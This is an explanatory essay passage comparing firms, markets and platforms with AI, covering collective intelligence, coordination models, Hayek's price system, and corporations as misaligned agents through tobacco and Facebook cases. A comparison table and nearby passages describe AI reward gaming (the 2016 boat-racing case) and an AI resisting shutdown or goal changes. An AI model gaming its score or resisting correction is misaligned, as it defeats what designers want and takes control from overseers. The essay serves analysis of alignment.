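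Yudkowsky goes further and says that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executives. He gives no data, but the claim is plausible. Strategy is hard to divide, and the people choosing between proposals may not recognise the best one.

The comparison with the smartest employee is a little unfair, though. In a company of 100,000 people, somebody will have predicted almost any disaster, while others will have been just as confident about disasters that never happened. The company could have used the right prediction only if it knew in advance whom to believe. The comparison with the chief executive doesn't have this problem, since everyone knows who that is. If the company does worse than its chief executive would, the organisation is lowering its performance, perhaps because the divisions resist the chief executive's plans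 or carry them out badly.

### Can organisations improve themselves?

Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to arise through self-improvement. An AI good at AI research could design a better AI, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky thinks companies can do little of this because almost all of their thinking happens in human brains, which they can't redesign. When they try to improve the organisation around those brains, they often end up with more bureaucracy.

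Bostrom was also doubtful. He wrote that the enormous effort people already put into making organisations and networks more efficient improves humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year at most. At 2 per cent a year, capacity would double every 35 years. Organisations also need constant reform just to avoid getting worse, because an arrangement that works well now may suit later conditions badly.

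The LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* takes the opposite view. It counts an organisation's computers and software as part of the organisation, so the size of its members' skulls doesn't limit its brainpower. Organisations can buy more computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research, and many do. The post concludes that organisations of more than human intelligence already exist and are trying to become more intelligent.

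The post is partly a reply to Luke Muehlhauser, who argued that organisations are less versatile than people. He said they might be better than most people at digging oil wells but are not usually the best at composing music, writing novels or proving theorems. The author answers that one should judge an organisation only on skills relevant to its goals, so it doesn't matter if an oil company can't compose. But by that standard Deep Blue would have been generally intelligent too, since its only goal was to win at chess.

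The argument about computers is much better. Yudkowsky's imaginary company couldn't have won at Go in 2010 by consulting its staff, but six years later DeepMind beat one of the world's best players by building a program. Bostrom's theory allows for this. *Superintelligence 5* explains that he thought the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but that each could eventually lead to the others. A large group of people could use its advantage on work that can be split up to build a machine that thinks better than any of them.

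AlphaGo didn't make DeepMind better at managing its staff or choosing its next project. A company improves itself in the sense that matters here only if its new tools help it make better tools. Engineers have long used computers to design faster chips, for example, but self-improvement speeds up only if each improvement makes the next one easier.

Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about this. One said that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, meaning that each extra person or pound adds less than the one before. Another replied that organisations "rule the world anyway". A third pointed out that progress can still be rapid, since humanity has achieved more in the past few centuries than ever before even though returns were already diminishing.

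Science may be an example. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues discover. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. Both explanations could be partly right, and any count of important advances is rough.

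The LessWrong argument shows that an organisation can exceed the limits of human brains if its machines count as part of it. But this is weak evidence that a company of people is superintelligent, because the machines would be responsible for most of the difference. The argument matters much more for companies whose members are machines.

### A model of teams

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how the abilities of people and AI systems combine in firms. In the model, each worker has a skill level for each task and a coordination level, which measures how well the worker works with others.

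Their main example is a firm that needs both coding and writing. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and for writers it is the other way round. If a and b are the average skills of a firm's members, its competence L is the harmonic mean of the two:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either skill is low. A coder or a writer working alone, with skills of 9 and 1, has a competence of only 1.8, although the ordinary average is 5. This is reasonable for something like a complicated program with a manual, since neither is much use if the other is bad. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, nearly three times that of either worker alone, even though nobody has learned anything. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

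The team is better than any of its members at work that needs both skills, but not at everything. Its average coding skill is 5, while each coder's is 9, so on a job that needed only coding it would do worse per person than the coders alone.

The model also explains why firms don't grow forever. If a firm has m workers and their average coordination is c, each worker produces:

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

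The middle part is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last part combines two effects: workers can build on what their colleagues do, but they also have to spread their attention over more colleagues. When c is less than 1, this part gets smaller as the firm grows. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

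Coders and writers both have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. For twelve workers, the model gives these results:

| Workers | Arrangement | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 coders | each working alone | 3.6 | 43.6 |
| 12 coders | two firms of six | 5.0 | 59.5 |
| 6 coders, 6 writers | one firm of twelve | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| 6 coders, 6 writers | two firms of six | 13.8 | 165.3 |

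Competence doesn't appear in the formula for a firm's best size, and only better coordination makes a larger firm worthwhile. If all the coders and writers became twice as skilled, each firm would produce twice as much but would still work best with six people.

Imas and colleagues therefore add a third kind of worker, the coordinator, who has a skill of only 1 at both tasks but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator working alone would produce about 2.3, less than anyone else. But adding one to a team of six raises the team's output from 82.7 to 91.0 and makes seven the best size for the firm. So the worker who would score worst on any individual test adds more than twice as much to the team as a coder produces alone. Krush had a somewhat similar effect on the World's chess team, though she was also one of its stronger players.

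The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. Imas and colleagues call this version of the model a little "ad hoc". According to the formula, 100,000 people would be the best size for a firm only if their average coordination was about 0.99998. Real companies of that size probably manage with much worse coordination because their hierarchies, which the model doesn't describe explicitly, let most employees deal with only a few colleagues.

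### When AI agents cross the coordination threshold

As coordination approaches 1, the best size of a firm grows without limit. Above 1, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Making a large firm a thousand times larger raises each worker's output by about 41 per cent if coordination is 1.05, but cuts it by about 82 per cent if coordination is 0.75. Imas and colleagues call agents with coordination above 1 "supercooperative".

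They argue that firms of people stay below it because people have limited attention and memory, find much of what they know hard to put into words, and have careers of their own to think about. Copies of an AI model might avoid some of these problems. One copy could give another all its unfinished work instead of a summary, and all the copies could work towards the same objective. Bostrom had made a similar argument about what he called a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal.

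Imas and colleagues describe four stages that AI might reach, though not necessarily in this order:

| Stage | Skill at tasks | Coordination | Best size of an all-AI firm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | at least that of the average person working alone, but not above the best person at every task | at least the human average, but below 1 | about 7 copies |
| Supercompetent AI | above every person at every task | no higher than 1 | about 7 copies |
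| Supercooperative AI | not above the best person at every task | above 1 | as large as demand allows |
| ASI | above every person at every task | above 1, and above every person | as large as demand allows |

Although Legg worked on both, the model's version of ASI is less demanding than Genewein and colleagues' because each copy has to beat only individual people, not large groups of experts.

In the first stage, teams of people can still beat AI. Copies of an AI all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so combining them doesn't make up for what each one lacks. In the example, everyone keeps their job, but competition from AI lowers prices, and the wages of coders and writers fall from 4.15 to 2.90. When AI becomes supercompetent, each copy produces more, but the best size for a firm is still about seven. Human coordinators now earn more than coders and writers because they can make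 teams of very skilled AI copies more productive.

Crossing the coordination threshold instead lets one giant AI firm take almost all the business, even if each copy is only moderately skilled, provided the market is large enough to buy everything the firm produces. In a small market, a giant firm couldn't sell most of its output, so firms of people and firms that combine people and AI can survive. Some human coordinators lose their jobs because the AI no longer needs their help. When ASI first arrives, coders and writers can still find work in the small market, but Imas and colleagues don't claim that this would continue as AI improved further.

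People could also lose their jobs suddenly before AI reaches the threshold. In one version of the example, AI coordination rises gradually from 0.80, and at around 0.85 all-AI firms become cheaper than firms of people. The number of employed coders and writers then drops from twelve to zero. If AI instead becomes more skilled within firms that already combine people and AI, those firms replace their coders and writers gradually.

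In this model, a firm could far exceed any existing company even if none of its members was more skilled than the best people. That would be close to Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence. But the model measures how much a firm produces and assumes that more output is always worth having if somebody will buy it. We can't use it to judge whether a million moderately skilled copies could discover general relativity, because a million failed attempts at the theory wouldn't add up to one success.

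AI agents still seem to be some way below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the system, because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work or didn't check it properly. In another 2025 study, adding agents made performance 39 to 70 per cent worse on tasks that required planning a sequence of steps. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to individual agents that can work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI's researchers have also found that agents trained together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the work.

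Imas and colleagues say that even if agents crossed the threshold, regulation, competition between AI providers, limited computing capacity and existing supply contracts would probably prevent a single giant firm from forming.

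## Markets and platforms: processing information without a single will

Firms stop growing when coordinating more people costs more than it brings in. Beyond that point, people coordinate by buying and selling in markets, which can involve billions of people with nobody in charge. Markets process more information than any company, but it is much harder to find anything in them that counts as a goal. Platforms are even harder to classify because they combine a market with a company that runs it.

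### The price of tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody ever has complete knowledge of an economy's resources, its production methods and what everyone wants. Economists often treat an economy as if somebody did, so that only the mathematical problem of finding the best plan remained. A committee of experts could perhaps collect the scientific part of this knowledge. But a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and official statistics lose it because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

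Hayek concluded that people who have this knowledge must make the decisions that depend on it. But they also need to fit their decisions in with everyone else's, and they can't follow everything that happens in the world. His example of tin shows how prices help:

1. A source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few people who know about it compete for the tin that is left, and its price rises.
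2. Other users see only the higher price. They use less tin or switch to another material, and they don't need to know what happened.
3. The extra demand raises the prices of those other materials, so the people who use them start to economise too.
4. Higher prices also make it worthwhile for other suppliers to fill the gap.

Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although hardly any of them know why and nobody has ordered them to. Hayek compared producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He thought the adjustments were never perfect and worked less well when prices were rigid. But he also thought that if someone had designed the price system, people would consider it one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind.

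### Could a computer do the same?

Hayek granted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result as a market. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), works out how much calculation this would take. Shalizi started from the work of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet pioneer of linear programming. According to *Programming the USSR*, Kantorovich imagined applying linear programming to the whole national economy.

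Linear programming finds the plan that scores highest on some measure without using more resources than there are. It assumes that everything is proportional, so that twice the cloth makes twice as many coats. With the best methods Shalizi knew of, the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to:

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose, m is the number of limits on them (such as the supply of steel), and ε (epsilon) is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the solving time grows roughly as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times bigger takes about 30 billion times as long.

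In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million different products. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to cover places as well as products. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and computing a single plan would take about a thousand years.

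Settling for a rougher plan hardly helps, because according to the formula, accepting an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the computing time. As far as Shalizi knew, calculating the right prices and letting people trade at them is no easier than calculating the plan itself. Real production makes the calculation harder, because many costs don't rise in proportion to output. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few people are on board.

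Dividing the problem among many computers that mostly ignore one another would help. Shalizi points out that each computer would then be very much like a firm, and prices could connect them as they do in a market. He cites Robert Axtell, who showed that people trading in pairs can get within a given distance of a stable set of prices in a time that grows only as n². However, the prices they reach depend partly on who happened to trade with whom first.

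These figures are 14 years old, and both computers and algorithms have improved. If a better algorithm made the time grow as n^2.5 instead of n^3.5, the thousand years would shrink to one. In 2012 some people already thought Paul Cockshott had shown that central planning was practicable, though Shalizi (2012) disagreed in a follow-up.

Shalizi's other objection is that even a fast enough computer needs an objective function, a formula that scores every possible plan, so somebody has to decide how many towels are worth one nappy. A firm can use profit as the score, but a whole economy can't, because profits are claims on things that other people produce, and an economy doesn't get richer by having claims on itself. Planners would have to decide the relative values of millions of products, and people disagree about those.

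### Why a market has no goal

A market doesn't need an objective function because nobody has to score the overall result. A canning company wants to keep making cans and a mine owner wants to sell tin, and neither needs an opinion about how the world's tin should be divided.

A market can process information without being an agent. List's conditions for agency require beliefs, goals, and actions that fit them. Prices arguably function as beliefs, since the price of tin rises when tin becomes scarce, and prices can be wrong. But nothing in a market represents a goal of the market itself, only the separate goals of the people who trade in it. Pettit's robot, by contrast, contains a specification that bottles should be upright, which it uses to choose what to do next.

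Prices tend to move until supply and demand are equal, but this tendency alone doesn't show that the market has a goal. A marble in a bowl also tends to end up at the bottom, and we can explain that without supposing that it wants to be there.

A better suggestion is that a market acts as if it aimed to satisfy people's wants in proportion to their money. Shalizi thinks that relying on markets implies a choice of values like this, which he finds ugly because at the extreme it lets poor people starve so that rich people can eat more. The suggestion helps predict where food will go, but the "goal" only summarizes what buyers want and can afford, and no part of the market uses it to decide anything. When a company misses its target, its managers can order the staff to try something else, whereas a market that misses its supposed target improves only if somebody sees a chance to make money or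 a government steps in.

People still speak of markets as nervous or greedy. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses the anthropologist Scott Atran's explanation of belief in gods. Atran thinks human brains evolved to detect predators, prey and other people quickly, so they often detect agents where there are none. The same tendency could explain why people see a fall in share prices as a mood.

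### Calling markets artificial intelligences anyway

Some writers group markets with AI even though markets have no goals. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems, while granting that they aren't AI in the usual sense. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues for the comparison at greater length in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He agrees with the political scientist Charles Lindblom that markets are "mindless and purposeless", but calls them intelligent because they take in information and turn it into something more valuable, in a way that outsiders can't easily follow.

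Danzig thinks that markets, bureaucracies and machines all reduce the world to a narrow kind of input, such as prices, boxes on a form or digits, and find patterns in it without understanding what causes them. He answers the objection that markets consist of people by saying that a pair of shoes is still artificial even though one person made it and another wears it. The comparison is weak because traders are part of the market, while the shoemaker is not part of the shoe.

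People once found markets and bureaucracies inhuman but got used to them, so he expects them to get used to intelligent machines too. He thinks that testing a machine before use won't be enough, and that people should supervise it as they do junior officials, with probation, audits and gradual promotion. He expects the most immediate problems to come from what companies and governments do with AI. He also argues that even a superintelligence would be powerless without data, so people who worry about superintelligence should also worry about who controls the data.

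The advice about supervision is sensible whether or not markets are intelligent. The point about familiarity is weaker, because people can stop complaining about something that still harms them. Danzig's definition also has the odd consequence that a system becomes less intelligent when somebody works out how it operates, because the definition requires opacity. He more or less accepts this, and says that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder.

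The likeness may also have weakened since 2022, when Danzig wrote that only people had insight into causes and that machines merely found correlations. He admitted in a note that this distinction might matter less than it seemed, because machines could already produce working code and fairly convincing poetry. Machines have improved a great deal since then, while markets haven't changed as much.

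Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and a colleague (2025) start from the same resemblance but reach almost the opposite conclusion. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they class large AI models with markets and bureaucracies, and argue that the models are not intelligent agents. They say that all these systems produce "lossy" summaries, which leave out details that nobody can recover afterwards. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

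Useful summaries can still cause trouble. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Farrell and Shalizi, gives an older example. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with bad until the mixture barely qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with such a technical system.

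Farrell and colleagues conclude that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from more urgent questions, such as who will gain from AI and whether it will make culture more uniform. They also want new institutions to limit the harm, as deposit insurance and financial regulators do for banks and markets.

One difficulty for this view is that a model has no beliefs or intentions if it is like a library, and its words can then get their meaning only from the people who wrote earlier texts. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even entirely new passages can get their meaning this way. It is harder to explain how a model can invent a name for something new, since no earlier writer used that name for it.

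A more practical difficulty is that AI systems now do more than produce text. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that the industry has turned to agents that plan, write software and carry out a series of actions in different apps, which makes language models harder to criticize. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be agents, but in 2025 they thought such systems were very far from human abilities. A model combined with a goal, a memory and access to a web browser may meet List's conditions even if the model alone doesn't.

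The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It stresses that statistical models trade performance in unusual situations for better performance on average. But handling unusual situations badly doesn't rule out being an agent, since many people handle them badly too.

The essay also denies that the older systems have anything like intentions. This is convincing for markets but much less so for bureaucracies, some of which have settled procedures for adopting goals and acting on them. Shalizi himself wrote in 2012 that getting a firm to act as if it had coherent goals is an achievement of social engineering. That seems right, and it implies that some organisations do act this way.

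### Three meanings of "platform"

Danzig describes Uber and Airbnb as hybrids of machines and markets, because they combine AI with techniques such as asking users for ratings. But "Uber" can mean the company, the software that matches passengers with drivers, or the whole system, including everyone who uses it. These differ in almost every way that matters for agency and intelligence:

| | Company | Ranking and matching software | Whole system, including users |
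|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | accounts, reports, news, new laws | locations, requests, ratings, clicks | whatever any user notices, but nobody has it all |
| What it optimises | profit, growth and other goals its managers set | a number that engineers chose, such as completed trips | nothing as a whole |
| How it learns | by hiring people, running experiments and changing strategy | by training on new data | as users adapt to the software and to one another |
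| How broad its abilities are | as broad as its employees' skills | narrow | very broad, but nobody can direct them |

The software on social media platforms works in a broadly similar way. It represents each user and post by an "embedding", a list of numbers that summarises the data about them, and uses these embeddings to predict what the user will respond to. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, such models are much cheaper to train than large language models, so companies can update them much more often.

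This software is closer to being an agent than a market is, because engineers give it an explicit target, such as clicks, even if that target is bad for users. But the target may play a role only during training. The finished model might just predict which posts people will click on, while a few lines of ordinary code put the most likely one at the top. Whether that counts as pursuing a goal is debatable, and even if it does, the software is about as narrow as the bottle-lifting robot.

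A ride-hailing platform is more like a small planned economy than like Hayek's tin market, because a company wrote the rule that sets the fare and can change it at any time. From outside, it can still look like a market. When it rains, more people want a lift, the fare goes up, and more drivers come out. Shalizi thinks planning can work within limited areas because profit gives a firm a clear, if narrow, objective.

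It can be hard to say where the company ends. Shalizi quotes Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and AI. Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations. It isn't clear how a ride-hailing driver should appear. A legally self-employed driver belongs at the end of a red line, but the company's software offers the jobs, sets the fares and can stop sending work.

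People who call a platform superintelligent often mix up the three meanings of "platform." The software handles thousands of requests a second, the company can fight a lawsuit or design a new product, and the users include experts on nearly every subject. But the company can't fight a lawsuit at the speed of its software, and it can't order its users to design a product.

It is reasonable to treat all three as parts of a single system, as different regions are parts of one brain, only if one part's knowledge and abilities can serve goals set by another. On most platforms this is true to a limited extent. Managers can look at statistics about what users buy, but they can't use the matching software to choose a strategy.

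### Does scale show generality?

Large markets and platforms handle far more information than any person could, but this is poor evidence of general intelligence. A market that sets 12 million prices does one kind of task 12 million times. On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent scores higher by succeeding in more kinds of environment, not by doing more of the same task.

When tin becomes scarce, its higher price gives chemists and engineers a reason to solve hundreds of different problems. One company redesigns its cans, another finds a new solder, and a third learns to recycle scrap. A defender of the market could point to this variety, but the chemists and engineers solve the problems, and the price only motivates them. Although a company also relies on its chemists, its managers can at least assign one to a problem. In a market, somebody has to offer money for a solution, and the goal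 belongs to that buyer rather than to the market.

Scale can help produce generality but doesn't prove it. Language models became good at many tasks partly because companies trained them on huge amounts of text about almost everything. A video platform's ranking software may also learn from a huge amount of data, but it stays narrow if it only learns to predict which video somebody will watch next. Generality depends on how well a system does on kinds of task that are new to it, and one can't tell that from the amount of data it processes.

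### When platforms run general models

As of 2026, large platforms run general AI models, and some provide personal agents for millions of users. A personal agent might read its user's messages, compare flights and buy a ticket. The platform can now do a much wider range of things, but it isn't obvious that the platform itself has become a general intelligence.

The AI model inside a platform company may well be general, depending on the definition. The company can use the model much as it uses its employees, for example by having a thousand copies study a new market. The company really does gain the model's ability this way, though that ability shouldn't be counted once for the model and again for the company. The platform's ranking software doesn't become general just because it runs in the same data centre as the model. If the company replaced that software with a general model, the ranking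 system would become general, and an engineer might then be able to change its goal by rewriting a sentence in its instructions.

Personal agents are different because each works for its own user. If a million people tell their agents to find a cheap flight to Lisbon on the same weekend, the agents compete for seats and fares go up, though none of them was trying to raise fares. Together they make up a market, however capable each one is.

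This could change if the company pooled what its agents learn. A personal agent picks up the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could collect, for example that a family's boiler has broken, or that they would fly on Tuesday to save £40. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that language models can already reduce Hayek's problem by helping an organisation combine records scattered across its offices, though the models will still leave things out. A company that combined what millions of agents learn could have much of a market's knowledge in one place.

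It would still face both of Shalizi's problems. It would need a great deal of computing power to plan with all this knowledge, and an objective function to define the plan's goal. Profit would be an adequate goal for the company, but not for everyone the plan affected. Some of the knowledge also doesn't exist until people have to choose. The family may not know whether £40 is enough until somebody offers it.

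The company also has a kind of control over its agents that nobody has over the tin market. Training a large model is so expensive that companies do it only occasionally, but they can quickly change the hidden prompt, which contains instructions that users don't see. If a company told its agents to prefer a particular airline, millions of them could start doing so the same day. Each would still be working for its user but also pursuing one of the company's goals, so in that respect it would make sense to count the agents as part of the company.

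Whether the platform as a whole is general therefore depends on how far the company can direct its agents. Suppose the company wants to find spare beds for people who have lost their homes in an earthquake. If it can set all its agents to work on this at once and combine what they find, it has general ability on a very large scale. If it has to ask each user first, and most ignore the message, the platform is still mainly a market.

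## Misalignment: how far profit-seeking firms resemble misaligned AI

The company behind a platform chooses the goals of its software and agents, so the company's own goals matter a great deal. People who call corporations misaligned AIs think those goals are bad because companies pursue profit, which often conflicts with what other people need. This claim is easier to check than the claims about intelligence, because lawsuits and leaks have made many internal company documents public.

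Whether a company is misaligned depends on whose interests are considered. A company can do exactly what its shareholders want and poison a river, or it can treat its customers well while its managers waste the shareholders' money. Writers who compare corporations with AI are mostly concerned with misalignment with the public, while economists have worried more about misalignment with shareholders.

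### Four writers on the profit motive

In an essay for Common Dreams, Jeremy Lent says that a real person who cared only about investors' returns, as corporations do, would be a sociopath. He traces the problem to the first corporate charters, in the seventeenth century, which limited investors' losses to the money they had put in. Investors kept the gains if a venture went well, but other people bore part of the loss if it went very badly, so investors could profit from recklessness. Lent would grant charters only to companies that accept social and environmental goals alongside financial ones.

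Chiang starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this couldn't stop and ask whether it was a good idea. He thinks companies lack this kind of insight, and he blames markets for eroding it in people by teaching them to go by what sells instead of their own judgement of what is good.

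But insight might not help, because a machine could understand that people would hate the strawberry fields and plant them anyway. Scott Alexander makes this point about companies in his Slate Star Codex essay. He argues that Facebook "knows" people enjoy spending time with friends offline, because it consists of people who know that, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge.

Stross argues that companies pursue money as a means to other ends. A company may exist to make beer or sell life insurance, but it goes bust without revenue, so all companies end up pursuing revenue. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things along the way, such as money, influence and their own survival. Stross adds that companies sometimes find it easier to change the rules than to sell more beer. He also concedes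 that, unlike the paperclip maximiser, companies have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that the people in charge of a company don't restrain it because their pay depends on the share price, which gives them the same "reward function" as the company they are supposed to govern. He wants companies to treat money as a driver treats petrol: you need enough of it to make the trip, but buying it isn't the purpose of the trip. O'Reilly's remedy is fairly close to Stross's account of the problem, since both treat money as a means to something else, but a company that followed O'Reilly's advice would stop seeking more money once it had enough.

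### Mapping the comparison

Together the four writers suggest five resemblances:

| | Misaligned AI | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy objective | designers give it a measurable target that stands in for what they want | owners and managers judge it by profit, share price or clicks |
| Harm where proxy and purpose part | it hits the target in a way nobody wanted | it earns more by selling something that hurts people |
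| Gaming | it finds loopholes in the scoring | staff meet a target or a rule on paper only |
| Money and influence | it gathers them because they help with almost any goal | it lobbies, funds friendly research and buys rivals |
| Resistance | it stops people from switching it off or changing its goal | it fights regulators and lawsuits |

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. In what became a well-known case of gaming, the program learned to drive in circles and hit the same few targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race.

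Gaming is better evidence for the comparison than the traits in the last two rows. Almost anyone with something to gain has those traits, including a burglar who wants money and resists arrest, so finding them in a company doesn't show that it resembles an AI in particular.

Companies also tend to be short-lived. Stross puts the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at under 20 years, compared with 60 in the 1950s. Such figures usually measure time in the index, and a company drops out when a rival buys it, even if its factories stay open. Even so, Wei, in *The singularity already happened*, doubts that most companies last long enough to carry out a plan to destroy humanity. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, a profit-seeking company may even have a reason to accept its own end, because its shareholders will often vote to sell it if the price is high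 enough.

### Cigarettes

In 1953 the presidents of five American tobacco companies met to agree on a response to growing public worry about smoking. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* summarises what a federal judge found, after a nine-month trial, about the next fifty years. In January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country, promising to put people's health above every other consideration in their business and denying that anybody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer. They had already documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, yet for more than forty years they continued to say that whether smoking caused lung cancer was an open question.

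The tobacco companies' pursuit of influence fits the comparison well. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. They used the funding to amplify sceptics. They also paid more than $600 million for the Tobacco Institute, which denied for four decades that smoking caused disease, and set up other bodies that hid their links to the industry. British American Tobacco acknowledged internally that one international committee existed for "throwing up a smoke screen".

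The companies gamed rules and measurements too. Machines that measured tar gave low readings for "light" cigarettes, partly because they drew in air through tiny holes in the filter. Smokers often covered the holes with their fingers or lips, and puffed harder to get their usual nicotine. The judge found that the companies had known for decades that these cigarettes were not meaningfully safer. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company, which shows that companies knew voluntary marketing codes didn't work. They promoted the codes to prevent laws that might work.

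The tobacco companies also clearly resisted correction. They began to evade their 1998 settlement with the American states almost as soon as they signed it. In 2006 the judge ordered them to publish corrective advertisements, but the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes that these appeared only in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals. The government had also wanted the companies to pay for a programme to help people stop smoking. According to JURIST's *Judge rules tobacco industry liable in racketeering lawsuit* (2006), the judge did not order one because a higher court had allowed only forward-looking remedies.

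The proxy part of the comparison fits much less well. When an AI games its score, its designers get something they didn't want, whereas tobacco shareholders wanted profit and got it. The deception may have been the most profitable choice. The 1998 settlement cost the companies at least $206 billion over 25 years, but if the executives of 1954 had foreseen it and discounted future costs by 10 per cent a year, they would have valued it at about $3 billion at most. A maximiser that discounts the future this way will accept enormous harm if it comes late enough.

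In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that a company's intent to defraud depends on the intent of particular employees. The judges doubted that combining what different employees knew could establish that intent, but they didn't need to settle this. The evidence allowed the trial judge to infer that chief executives and heads of research knew the truth and approved statements that contradicted it. The lies therefore look more like the work of people using a company to commit fraud than the product of a system that nobody understood or controlled.

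Some staff may have believed part of what the companies said. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes 1995 slides in which Philip Morris scientists doubted that nicotine alone explained why people kept smoking. Others objected. Victor DeNoble, a Philip Morris researcher, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984. Jeffrey Wigand, the head of research at Brown & Williamson, lost his job in 1993 and later told his story on television.

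### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's case is closer to what AI researchers mean by a bad proxy. In January 2018 the company changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the purpose was to help people connect more and consume less media alone. Axios reported that Facebook would measure success by engagement, such as comments, instead of time spent on the platform.

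*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on internal documents that, as Nieman Lab noted, former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. Facebook staff measured "meaningful social interactions" with points. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score for whether the people involved were friends or strangers.

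Leaving the multipliers aside, a post with 1,000 likes and no comments earned 1,000 points, while one with 100 likes and 40 long comments earned 1,300. An insulting comment could earn as many points as a kind one if it was long enough. The publisher BuzzFeed published a popular list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If only a tenth of the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 48,000 likes.

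Publishers and politicians noticed the effects. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Facebook's own data scientists warned that reshared posts contained far too much misinformation and violence. In surveys, many users said their feeds had got worse.

The company had a second motive. Comments and original posts had been falling through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, though people spent less time on the site, as Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had predicted. A company that only maximised time spent wouldn't have made this change, but Facebook had still replaced one proxy with another.

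The staff who objected proposed removing a boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of users would share, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed it for political and health content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg would test the idea but not launch it if it significantly reduced the engagement measure. About a year and a half later, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

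The first three rows of the table hold for Facebook. It had a stated purpose and used a number as a proxy for it, and publishers and political parties learned to raise the number in ways that defeated the purpose. Zuckerberg resisted correction to some extent, knowing what the trade-off was, but the ranking software did not.

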